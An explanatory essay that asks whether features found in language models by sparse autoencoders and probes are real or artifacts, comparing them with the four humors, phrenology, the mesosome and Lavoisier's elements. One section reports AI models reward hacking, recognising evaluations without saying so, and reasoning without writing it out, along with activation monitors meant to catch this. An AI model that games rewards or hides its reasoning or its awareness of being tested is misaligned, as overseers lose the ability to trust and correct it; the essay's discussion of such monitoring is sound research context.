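# Are the features found in neural networks real, or artifacts of our own concepts like the four humors?

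## What is a feature, and what is the worry about the four humors?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. They usually explain these computations in terms of features. A feature is one thing that a network represents about its input, such as the language of a text or the mention of a particular bridge. Since 2023 researchers have extracted millions of candidate features from language models, the networks behind chatbots, and have given many of them short English names. They have not settled whether these features are parts of the network's computation or categories that the researchers imposed on it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) asked whether features might be "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no position, but they saw the recurrence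 of similar features across models as a hint that features are more than that.

### Layers, activations and directions

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear rule (such as replacing negative numbers with zero) and outputs a new list. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts the next token well, but nobody decides what the numbers passed between layers should stand for.

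An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A list of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 4,000 numbers is likewise a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. An activation's projection on a direction of length 1 is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, the activation (3, 1) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). Researchers usually propose that if "French text" is a feature of a network, there is a direction on which French inputs have large projections and other inputs have small ones.

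Each layer is already divided into neurons, so researchers could look for features in single neurons instead of directions. Some neurons, such as the curve detectors in early image networks, do match a recognisable property. Others respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. In a small language model, for example, Bricken and colleagues found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. More recently, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed and seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at once. But most research on features has looked for them in directions, because of a hypothesis called superposition.

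The hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, at most 4,000 directions can all be at right angles to each other. Any further feature must have a direction that overlaps with others, so measuring one feature also picks up some of the features whose directions overlap with its own. The overlap does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs, a condition called sparsity.

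Suppose a layer has two numbers and represents three features, which are French text, mentions of coffee, and computer code. Each feature has a direction of length 1 at 120 degrees to the other two, like the spokes of a wheel. An English text that mentions coffee with strength 2 produces an activation of length 2 along the coffee direction. Its projection is 2 on the coffee direction and −1 on each of the others, because they point partly away from it. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives 2, 0 and 0, which is correct. A French text about coffee, with both features at strength 2, gives 1, 1 and 0, which identifies the correct features but at half their strength. If all three features are equally strong, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues,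 2026) uses the same arrangement to show that recovery can be perfect for one feature at a time and impossible for all three.

Training can find such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about what this implied for full-sized models. One important difference is that the experimenters chose the toy network's features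 and could check the result against them, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a language model.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as much a feature as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but that would exclude properties that no chemist has noticed yet, which a network that predicts how proteins fold may well have learned. They preferred to define a feature as a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

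### Two ways of finding features

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's methods into two groups. In the first, researchers start with a human concept and search the network for it. In the second, they take the network apart and only then ask what the parts do.

Probing is a concept-first method. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents sadness. They collect a thousand sad passages and a thousand neutral ones, run them through the network, and record the activations at one layer. Then they train a small classifier to distinguish the two sets using only the activations. A linear classifier amounts to one direction and a threshold. It projects each activation onto the direction and classifies the passage as sad if the result is high enough. The researcher has therefore named the direction before finding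 it. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, probing can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels at the start. It is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and its job is to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors drawn from a large learned list. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

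Encoder: fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Decoder: x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Loss: the average over many activations x of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is an activation, and i runs through the units of the autoencoder, which researchers call latents. For each latent, the encoder multiplies the activation by a learned vector eᵢ, entry by entry, and sums the products. It then adds a learned constant bᵢ and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero. The result, fᵢ(x), is how active latent i is on that input, and for most latents it is zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activity by a second learned vector, dᵢ, and adds the results to a constant vector c to get x̂, the rebuilt activation. The vectors dᵢ together form the dictionary.

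The first term of the loss, ‖x − x̂‖², is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the activity of all the latents, each weighted by the length of its vector, ‖dᵢ‖. (Without that weighting, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate.) The number λ sets how much activity counts relative to error. At λ = 0 the loss does not favour short descriptions, and at a very high λ it is lowest when every latent is zero. Researchers choose λ and the number of latents in advance, and the equations are built on the assumption that a good description is a short sum of directions.

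Templeton and colleagues trained three of these autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. An average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance of the originals. In the largest autoencoder, roughly 65% of the latents were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues call the units "features", while Shi and colleagues call them "latents", on the grounds that the method has yet to establish that they match the network's own features.

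Training gives each latent a number but no label. To label it, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it is most active and writes down what they have in common. To check such labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand activating texts fitted the label of each of four selected latents. Almost all the texts with strong activations fitted, but those with weak activations fitted less well. This tests whether the concept is present when the latent is active. It proved harder to measure whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. An automated interpretability score measures how often a language model that sees only the label correctly predicts where the latent will be active. Shi and colleagues note that a high score does not show whether the network uses the concept described.

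Good labels are also fairly easy to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. People looked for a common pattern in sets of sentences that scored highest along a given direction in the network. They found one in 80% of the sets when the directions were the network's own coordinates, and in 82% when the directions were random. They found a pattern in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. Sentences that lie far out in the same direction do resemble each other, even when the direction is chosen at random.

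### The worry

For about two thousand years, physicians explained health, illness and temperament by four fluids: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. They thought a listless, sorrowful patient had too much black bile. The scheme had a place for every patient and complaint because people designed it that way, but it was wrong about how the body works. A dictionary of named latents could be complete in the same way. It covers more or less every activation because researchers trained it to reconstruct them all, and its latents have names because the labelling procedure always produces a name. Both would be true even if the network computed with entirely different units, so neither is much evidence that the network computes with these latents.

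A latent labeled "sadness" might be active on condolence letters, break-up songs and the final chapters of some novels. It could be an artifact, a finding that doesn't reflect anything the network has learned. The fault could lie with the data, the method or the label.

In ordinary English, "funeral", "tears" and "sorry for your loss" often appear close together. A procedure that compresses a network's activations on English text may well find that cluster even if the network has learned nothing about it. The latent would then reflect how people write. The choice of text for training the autoencoder also matters. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had one. A "sadness" latent might similarly appear or disappear depending on the share of song lyrics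 in the sample.

Or the network might represent mood well, but in a form that the method can't express. Suppose it places each text on a smooth curve that runs from despair through wistfulness to contentment, with no boundaries. An autoencoder can only return separate directions, few of them active at once. It would cover the curve with a handful of latents, one of them over the stretch that English speakers happen to call sad. The network would represent mood, but the boundary between "sadness" and its neighbours would come from the algorithm.

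A latent can pick out something the network does use and still be mislabeled. For example, a researcher might label a latent "sadness" because its twenty strongest examples are all condolences, when examples further down the list include "we regret to inform you that your parcel is delayed" and "unfortunately, this item is out of stock". The latent actually tracks stock expressions of regret, and the label was a guess from too few examples. Similarly, phlegm exists, but physicians were wrong about what it did. It would be a bigger leap to go from "this latent is active on text about sadness" to "the model is sad". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces some of this confusion to the word "feature", which researchers use both for a component inside the network and for the property of the input that the component represents. Philosophers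 call the component the vehicle and the property the content, and a researcher can be right about either one and wrong about the other.

How much a name can bear depends on what somebody has shown. Shi and colleagues set out six levels of claim:

1. Some decoder reads the feature from the activation better than a guess that ignores the activation.
2. A decoder of a stated kind reads it to a stated accuracy.
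3. Researchers have recovered the feature's own direction.
4. The rebuilt activation can stand in for the original without changing what the network does.
5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the proposed route.
6. An account in terms of features predicts results that nobody fitted it to.

They don't treat these as a ladder on which each rung includes the ones below. The label "sadness" looks the same at every level.

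### Why the names matter

It matters more whether a network has a feature for deception than whether it has one for sadness. Templeton and colleagues found some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that they described in terms of lying, deception, power-seeking, and dangerous or criminal content. They warned against reading too much into this, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. For example, a latent that is active on novels about con men would deserve the label "deception". Williams and colleagues add that on the standard philosophical account, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief, and it is highly controversial whether language models have intentions at all. The label therefore implies an intention that no one has tested for.

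Sharkey and colleagues reply that a monitor can be useful in practice even if it doesn't distinguish mechanisms that recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that produce it, because flagging both still catches the dangerous cases. That seems right when a person investigates each alarm. The argument is much weaker when someone takes the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety, because a latent that covers only part of what its name suggests will miss the rest.

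Developers already draw conclusions of this kind. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it partly with a method that translates activations directly into English sentences, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Using this method, the auditors reported cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated", and they corroborated these cases with independent methods. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for reward hacking, or collecting the reward for a task by cheating at it. It reports an internal signal that accompanies the cheating. Calling that signal knowledge, as the title does, is a stronger claim than saying that it accompanies the cheating.

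Reliance on such signals is likely to grow. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models and towards uses such as monitoring activations for misaligned behaviour. Part of the reason is that the older way of checking on a model, reading what it writes, may be getting less dependable, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

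## How did the four humors and other old classifications fail?

It helps to know what was wrong with the four humors before comparing a latent with one of them, and the answer is not obvious. Three of the four fluids exist. Physicians who believed in the humors could point to patients who got better, and psychologists later found something close to the four temperaments in questionnaire data. Phrenology and the bacterial mesosome failed for other reasons, and most of Lavoisier's list of chemical elements was correct.

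### The four humors

The earliest surviving account of all four humors is in *On the Nature of Man*, a Greek treatise of about 400 BC that Aristotle credited to Polybus, the son-in-law of Hippocrates. On this account people are healthy when the four are well mixed and in the right proportions. They fall ill when there is too much or too little of one humor, or when one separates from the rest. Each fluid was either hot or cold and either wet or dry. Physicians tied the resulting grid to the seasons and, later, to temperaments:

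| | Wet | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | Blood: spring, sanguine (cheerful) | Yellow bile: summer, choleric (quick to anger) |
| Cold | Phlegm: winter, phlegmatic (calm) | Black bile: autumn, melancholic (sad) |

Anyone could check the evidence for the four humors. People cough up more phlegm in winter, the cold and wet season. One drug makes a patient vomit phlegm and another makes the same patient vomit bile, so Greek physicians inferred that both fluids were already in the body. The number four may have come from looking at blood. In 1921 the Swedish pathologist Robin Fåhræus pointed out that blood left standing in a glass settles into a dark clot, a red layer, a thin pale layer and a yellow liquid. If he was right, the physicians saw four real layers and took them for the four ingredients of the body.

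Physicians could make far more than four diagnoses with the four humors. A humor could be excessive, scarce, corrupted or in the wrong place, and it could cause harm in the liver, the lungs, the joints or anywhere else. Four humors, four faults and ten organs give 160 possible diagnoses, and combining humors gives more. Because physicians could fit every fever and rash to some diagnosis, no fever or rash could count against the theory.

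Recoveries seemed to confirm humoral theory. In *Letters of Guy Patin*, the seventeenth-century Paris physician describes a colleague, Cousinot, who came down with severe rheumatism in about 1633. His doctors bled him 64 times in eight months, then began to purge him, and he improved and eventually recovered. The purging may have helped, or the illness may have run its course, but Patin called people who credited the purge "idiots" and insisted that it would have been useless if bleeding had not first subdued "the wandering humour". Ambroise Paré, a royal surgeon of the previous century, bled a young man 27 times in four days. According to *Once upon a time, inflammation*, he recorded this so that young surgeons would not be too shy about drawing blood.

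Doctors did not treat failures as evidence against bleeding either. An anonymous British review from 1836, headed *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* after one of the books it discussed, described their reasoning. Practitioners of the previous generation had believed that a large enough bleeding could stop an inflammation at once. If the inflammation persisted, they concluded they had not taken enough blood and bled the patient again. The reviewer also explained why the treatment could look effective. During an outbreak of eye disease in the army, surgeons bled soldiers until they fainted, and the inflamed eyes turned pearly white. When the circulation recovered, the vessels filled again and the disease was still there.

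By this time many physicians explained bleeding as a cure for inflammation rather than a way to rebalance the humors. This weakens Patin's cures as evidence for humors, because later physicians took the same sort of cures as evidence for a different theory.

Several discoveries, rather than a single experiment, discredited the humors. In 1628 William Harvey calculated that the heart pumps out more blood in half an hour than the whole body contains, so the blood must circulate. The older physiology held that the liver constantly made blood from food and the body used it up. In 1761 Giovanni Battista Morgagni published some 700 case histories that matched patients' symptoms with damage to particular organs. Chemists separated blood and bile into many substances, none of which behaved like a humor. In 1846 Carl von Rokitansky, a leading Viennese pathologist, still traced many diseases to a faulty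 mixture of the blood. Rudolf Virchow attacked the idea, Rokitansky gave it up, and in 1858 Virchow's *Cellular Pathology* located disease in the body's cells. Researchers then discovered that specific microbes cause many fevers.

Pierre Louis, a Paris physician, is often credited with refuting bloodletting by counting deaths. His figures are more modest than that. The epidemiologist Alfredo Morabia goes through them in the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*. Louis selected 77 patients with a well-defined pneumonia, all of them in perfect health before it began. Every one of them had lost blood to the lancet or to leeches, so he could not compare bleeding with no bleeding. He compared early bleeding with late:

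| First bleeding | Patients | Average age | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 4 | 41 | 41 | 44% |
| Days 5 to 9 | 36 | 38 | 25% |

The illness was about three days shorter on average in the early group, but more of that group died, a result that Louis called "startling and apparently absurd". The figures do not show that early bleeding killed people. Patients had to survive to day 5 to join the late group, and Louis noted that patients over fifty were more common among those bled on the first day, though he found no difference in the severity of symptoms between the two groups. With so few patients, the difference in deaths could also be due to chance (Morabia gives a p-value of 0.07). Still, the figures make it hard to believe that early bleeding saved many people. Louis continued to recommend bleeding for severe inflammations of important organs.

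Louis was arguing against François Broussais, not humoral theory. Broussais held that all fevers came from inflamed organs and treated them with leeches, of which France imported 42 million in 1833. His theory had already lost support by the time Louis's book appeared in 1835, so the book's effect on practice is hard to assess. In Sweden, leeching remained common among provincial doctors until the early 1860s. According to the historical study *The Open Body Closed*, they dropped bloodletting as it came to be something that quacks and peasants did, rather than after an open assessment of its merits. In *An Essay Read before the Medical Association of the State of Georgia* (1860), the American doctor Southgate asked whether his colleagues had given up bleeding because they had seen it do harm or because they were following a few leaders.

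Dubova and Goldstone (2023), in *Carving joints into nature*, offer a general reason why classifications last so long. Once scientists adopt a set of concepts, they measure the properties those concepts pick out more carefully than other properties, report results in the same terms, and tend to overlook differences between things that share a name. As a result, the evidence fits the concepts better than it otherwise would. For example, a humoral physician who recorded whether each patient was hot or cold, and moist or dry, would have filled a casebook with evidence that fit the theory of humors.

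The four temperaments reappeared in psychology in the mid-twentieth century. The psychologist Hans Eysenck gave people long questionnaires about their habits and moods, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying scores that would explain the correlations among their answers. Two scores, extraversion (how outgoing a person is) and neuroticism (how easily a person becomes upset), accounted for much of the correlation. Eysenck pointed out that the old temperaments fit the four combinations of high and low scores. Melancholics are introverted and easily upset, cholerics are outgoing and easily upset, phlegmatics are introverted and stable, and sanguine people are outgoing and stable.

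So the Greek categories captured something about how traits go together, although bile had nothing to do with it. How much they captured is debatable. Any two axes produce four quadrants, and most people score near the middle of both, so the data do not form four clusters. The questionnaires were also written in a language that had absorbed centuries of humoral vocabulary and still uses words like "phlegmatic".

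There is a further problem with the axes themselves. In 1970 the psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed turning them by about 45 degrees. Writing E for extraversion and N for neuroticism, both measured from the average, his two dimensions are roughly:

Anxiety = (N − E) / √2

Impulsivity = (N + E) / √2

On Eysenck's axes, a person who scores −1 on extraversion and 1 on neuroticism is an unstable introvert. On Gray's axes, the same person scores 1.41 on anxiety and 0 on impulsivity. Gray's axes are a rotation of Eysenck's, which leaves the distances between people unchanged, so both pairs reproduce the questionnaire answers equally well. The melancholic temperament fills a quadrant in Eysenck's system but lies at the end of the anxiety axis in Gray's. Since the questionnaire answers couldn't be used to choose between the systems, Gray had to argue for his using the effects of drugs and brain damage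 on how animals respond to reward and punishment.

### Phrenology

Around 1800 Franz Joseph Gall, a physician in Vienna, proposed that the mind consists of separate faculties, each with its own organ in the brain. He believed that a large organ pushes out the skull above it, so an examiner could read a person's character by feeling for bumps. His list had 27 faculties, including parental love, cunning, a sense of colour and an instinct for murder.

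Phrenologists chose a mental faculty first, then used stereotypes to decide whose heads to examine for evidence of it. *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi, 2018) describes how they located the organ of "Amativeness", or sexual feeling, by feeling the heads of "emotional" young women and recent widows. For "Combativeness", they looked instead for flat places on the heads of peoples they considered peaceable.

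In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens tested the theory by removing parts of the brains of pigeons, hens and other animals and observing what the surviving animals could no longer do. Gall had placed the sexual instinct in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. A bird without its cerebellum could still see, hear and try to move, but it could not coordinate its steps or its flight. A pigeon without its cerebral hemispheres would fly if thrown into the air and swallow food placed in its beak, but it did almost nothing on its own initiative. When Flourens cut the hemispheres away slice by slice, the animal's abilities faded together rather than one at a time. He concluded that the hemispheres work as a whole, with no separate organs inside them.

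Flourens's experiment was far better than anything the phrenologists had done, but his conclusion was half wrong. In 1861 Paul Broca linked loss of speech to damage in one part of the frontal lobe. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig showed that a weak electric current at particular points on a dog's cortex moved particular muscles. Flourens's cuts were coarse, and he could detect only the loss of abilities that pigeons have and that he knew how to test. His results were good evidence against Gall's organs, but much weaker evidence that the brain had no organs at all.

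Broca's work did not support Gall's map either. Broca and Carl Wernicke found language areas around the level of the ear, whereas phrenologists had put the organ of language below the eye. Only the general idea that different parts of the brain do different things survived.

Parker Jones and colleagues were the first to test the bumps on a large scale, using MRI scans of 5,724 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study. For each person, a program measured the curvature of the scalp at 40,962 points and averaged it over patches about half the width of a fingertip. The researchers then found answers in the Biobank questionnaires that could stand in for 23 of Gall's 27 faculties. For example, they used the number of sexual partners for Amativeness and beef consumption for the instinct for murder. They dropped twelve of the 23, mostly occupations with too few members in the sample, and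 tested the rest with a correction for the number of comparisons. They found no statistically significant effect anywhere on the head.

The researchers chose the stand-ins partly as a joke, so a determined phrenologist could dismiss a null result. A second test is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the faculties. Gall's method required the scalp to follow the shape of the brain underneath. When the researchers compared scalp curvature with the folding of the cortex below it, the folding explained at most 2.5% of the variation in curvature at any point. Nobody could have read a person's faculties from the skull, even with a perfect list of them. The strongest relationships were on the face, where they were probably artifacts.

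They also mapped the correlations with sexual partners without the statistical threshold, and named a suggestive patch on the forehead the "frontal horn", although phrenologists had put Amativeness at the back of the head. They did this to show how easily people can read meaning into noise, as a well-known brain scan of a dead salmon had done. Chance matches with real findings can mislead in the same way. In 1998 surgeons made a patient laugh by stimulating a spot close to Gall's organ of mirth, but with 27 organs on one head, some were bound to be near something relevant.

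Parker Jones and colleagues list several of Gall's faculties that have modern counterparts in brain imaging, such as "Number", which resembles current work on arithmetic skill, and "Cautiousness", which resembles work on harm avoidance. Gall may have got a few categories right, or he and modern researchers may agree because they started from the same everyday words. Dubova and Goldstone point out that psychologists still sort the mind mostly by folk categories and by a scheme more than a century old.

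### The mesosome

In the 1950s microbiologists began to look inside bacteria with electron microscopes, and in some species they saw folded membranes that light microscopes could not show. Nanninga (2023) describes how they interpreted these membranes in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, a memoir of his laboratory in Amsterdam. Fitz-James named the structure the mesosome in 1960 because it lay in the middle of the cell. Woutera van Iterson, who directed the Amsterdam laboratory, suspected that it was the bacterial version of a mitochondrion, the part of animal and plant cells that supplies energy. Antoinette Ryter studied series of thin slices and proposed that the cell's DNA was attached to the mesosome, and that the mesosome split in two and pulled the copies of the DNA apart.

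An electron microscope works in a vacuum, so nobody could use one to look at a living cell. Most researchers first hardened the cells with a chemical fixative, usually osmium tetroxide, then embedded them in resin and cut very thin slices. Around 1967 Nanninga began to use freeze-fracturing, a newer technique that doesn't require a fixative. The researcher freezes the cells quickly, breaks them open and makes a metal cast of the broken surface. Nanninga found no mesosomes in unfixed cells of *Bacillus subtilis* prepared this way, but he did find them when he treated cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing and fracturing them.

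That comparison isolates the effect of the fixative, since both sets of cells were frozen and fractured. Nanninga ended his 1971 paper with only a mild warning that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions from fixed cells. Audiences at his conference talks still reacted with disbelief and sometimes, he writes, with "outspoken hostility". Other groups ran more fixation experiments, and by the mid-1980s microbiologists had agreed that the mesosome was an artifact. Different laboratories had reproduced it without difficulty for more than twenty years because they were damaging the cells in the same way.

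Philosophers of science have argued ever since about what kind of reasoning exposed the mesosome as an artifact. The dispute is about robustness, the principle that a result is more likely to be real if independent methods agree on it. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the mesosome was a test case for this principle and that the principle failed. According to the summary of his argument in *Defending Robustness* (Culp, 1994), microscopists spent fifteen years treating images from various preparation techniques as support for the mesosome, then decided that the techniques had produced it. Rasmussen also thought their reasoning was circular, because they judged experiments by whether they gave the expected results.

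Culp thought the principle had worked because, in her view, microbiologists believed in mesosomes while the more diverse body of evidence supported them, and gave them up once the more diverse body of evidence was against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* objects that when some methods show a structure and others do not, the principle needs a way to measure which side is more robust, and nobody has produced one.

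Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, denied that agreement between methods had much to do with how scientists judged mesosomes. He argued that scientists trust an image when they have reason to think the process behind it is reliable. They had reason to trust chemical fixation until experiments showed that the fixatives damage membranes directly. Marcel Weber made the similar but simpler argument that microbiologists used ordinary causal reasoning to show that fixation causes mesosomes. Rasmussen replied in 2001 that the two sides in the dispute had understood the rules of good method differently and had changed their understanding over time. Hudson (2003) answered him in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*.

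Nanninga's experiment fits the accounts of Hudson and Weber better than Culp's. Once a researcher could make mesosomes appear by adding osmium tetroxide, nobody needed to count the methods for and against them. But Culp is partly right, because researchers needed a second method to find that unfixed cells had no mesosomes. Agreement among several kinds of chemical fixation would not have shown this, since they could all damage membranes in a similar way.

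Biologists can break cells open, spin the contents in a centrifuge and recover nuclei and mitochondria more or less intact. They can then check whether these isolated parts still carry out the chemistry attributed to them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody ever managed to isolate a mesosome.

An artifact can still carry information. In *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* (2022), researchers treated *Bacillus subtilis* with a toxic compound and prepared treated and untreated cells for the electron microscope. Mesosome-like membranes were frequent in the treated cells and inconspicuous in the untreated ones. Antibiotics have similar effects. The amount of these membranes therefore depends on the state of the cell's membrane, and someone could use it as a rough sign of damage without believing that healthy bacteria contain mesosomes.

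### Lavoisier's table

In 1789 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier published a table of 33 "simple substances". He included a substance if chemists had not yet found a way to break it down, and it would have to leave the table if they did. He did not claim to know what matter is ultimately made of. Water had long been considered an element, but he left it out because he had recently shown that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen.

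His entries have had different fates:

| Entries in 1789 | Number | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, nitrogen, hydrogen, sulphur, phosphorus, carbon and 17 metals | 23 | Still elements |
| The "radicals" of muriatic, fluoric and boracic acid | 3 | Unknown in 1789; chemists later identified chlorine, fluorine and boron |
| Lime, magnesia, baryta, alumina and silica | 5 | Compounds of oxygen with another element |
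| Light and caloric | 2 | Not chemical substances |

Of the 33 entries, 23 survive as they stood, or about 70%. Counting the three radicals raises the total to 26, but that is a little generous, because Lavoisier believed that all acids contain oxygen and expected muriatic acid to consist of oxygen and an unknown element. The acid turned out to contain only hydrogen and chlorine. Oxygen is a real element, but the name he coined for it comes from the Greek for "acid-former", and not all acids contain it.

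Lavoisier suspected that the five earths in his table of elements were compounds and said that chemists might soon have to remove them. In 1808 Humphry Davy used an electric battery to extract new metals from lime, magnesia and baryta. Silicon and aluminium followed in the 1820s. The rest of the table was unaffected, because each entry depended on its own experiments. Humoral theory gave physicians no comparable way to test phlegm and remove it from the list while keeping the other three humors.

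Lavoisier explained heat as caloric, a weightless fluid that flowed from hot bodies into cold ones. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring cannon produced heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machine, which is hard to explain if the metal contains a limited stock of fluid. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much mechanical work produces a given amount of heat. Physicists came to understand heat as energy in transit and abandoned caloric.

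Some of what chemists said about caloric remained true. Votsis (2025), in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, gives the example of thermal expansion. Chemists thought that particles of caloric repel each other, so adding caloric to a body raised its internal pressure and made it expand. In the modern account, the added energy makes the particles of ordinary matter move faster and collide harder. Adding heat raises the pressure and expands the body in both accounts, and only the cause of the pressure differs.

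Even the entries that survived have changed in meaning. Chemists now define an element by the number of protons in its nucleus, which Lavoisier could not have known about, and most elements in nature are mixtures of atoms with different masses. How to arrange the elements is less settled than what the elements are. Dubova and Goldstone mention hundreds of alternatives to Mendeleev's periodic table, including one for earth scientists that groups elements by their geological behaviour. These mostly rearrange the same elements. Lavoisier's test supported treating sulphur as a unit, but it did not determine which other elements it belongs with.

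### Four kinds of failure

The humors make a confusing comparison because several things were wrong with them at once. One problem is that nothing in the world matches the description of black bile, which is also true of caloric. Biologists have an old safeguard against this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *vera causa*, or true cause. It requires the evidence that a thing exists to be independent of the evidence that it would explain something. No physician could provide such independent evidence for black bile. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group did provide it when they explained some odd patterns of inheritance in fruit flies by an extra X chromosome. They then looked through a microscope and found the extra chromosome in exactly the flies with the odd pattern.

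Lavoisier's earths were real substances put in the wrong group. Some of the ancient planets, another of Votsis's examples, were also real things in the wrong group. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, because both move against the background of the stars, and left out the Earth. Later astronomers kept the category but corrected which bodies belonged to it. A "sadness" latent that is active on condolences and on apologies for late parcels might need only this kind of correction.

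The mesosome was an artifact of how the bacteria were prepared, and more work with the same fixative would not have revealed that. Nanninga had to change the preparation while keeping the bacterium the same. For a sparse autoencoder, the equivalent of the preparation includes the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size and the training text.

The temperaments were a usable summary that physicians mistook for a mechanism. A person's place in Eysenck's melancholic quadrant predicts fairly well how they will answer a question about worrying. But a physician who inferred an excess of black bile and prescribed a purge was treating a cause that did not exist. Similarly, a "deception" latent could accurately predict which answers are deceptive even if suppressing it did not make the model more honest.

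## What would make a category the network's own?

Humoral medicine and the caloric theory of heat both fitted a lot of evidence before scientists gave them up. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how strongly a good fit supports a theory, and about what else could justify belief in something nobody can see. Their examples were emeralds, electrons and light, but their arguments also apply to features in neural networks, and most of them suggest something a researcher could check.

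### Evidence that fits more than one category

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore both fit the evidence, but the first implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

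Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to dismiss the word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a person starts with. "Bleen" means the reverse of "grue": blue if examined before the date and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen, so for them "green" is the word with a date in it. Goodman concluded that people are right to prefer "green" because it is "entrenched", meaning that it has a long record of use in past predictions.

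Lecture slides from Oxford Philsoc, a philosophy society, define a gas as "inertactive" if it fails to react in tests before 23 March 1962 and reacts in tests from that day on. Every earlier test of xenon had supported calling it inertactive as much as calling it inert. That evening, Neil Bartlett made xenon react with platinum hexafluoride. The definition is contrived, since somebody picked the date afterwards, but chemists had overlooked that xenon was inert only towards the substances they had tried.

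Cases like this arise in neural networks without anyone contriving them. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) mentions an image classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If the wolves in a set of pictures all stand in snow and the huskies don't, "wolf" and "snow" pick out the same pictures. Telling the two categories apart requires a different picture, such as one of a wolf in a meadow.

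For directions in an activation space, the problem is a matter of simple algebra. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 passages, half of them sad, and a layer of 4,000 numbers, and finds a direction w that separates the sad passages from the rest. The 2,000 activations span at most 2,000 dimensions. That leaves at least 2,000 dimensions at right angles to all of them. Take any vector v from those and add it to w:

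(w + v) · x = w · x + v · x = w · x, for every one of the 2,000 activations x

The new direction gives every passage the same score as the old one, but the two can give completely different scores to the next passage. With enough varied passages, the activations span the whole space, and no other direction gives the same scores. Even then, many directions with slightly different scores will usually sort all the passages the same way.

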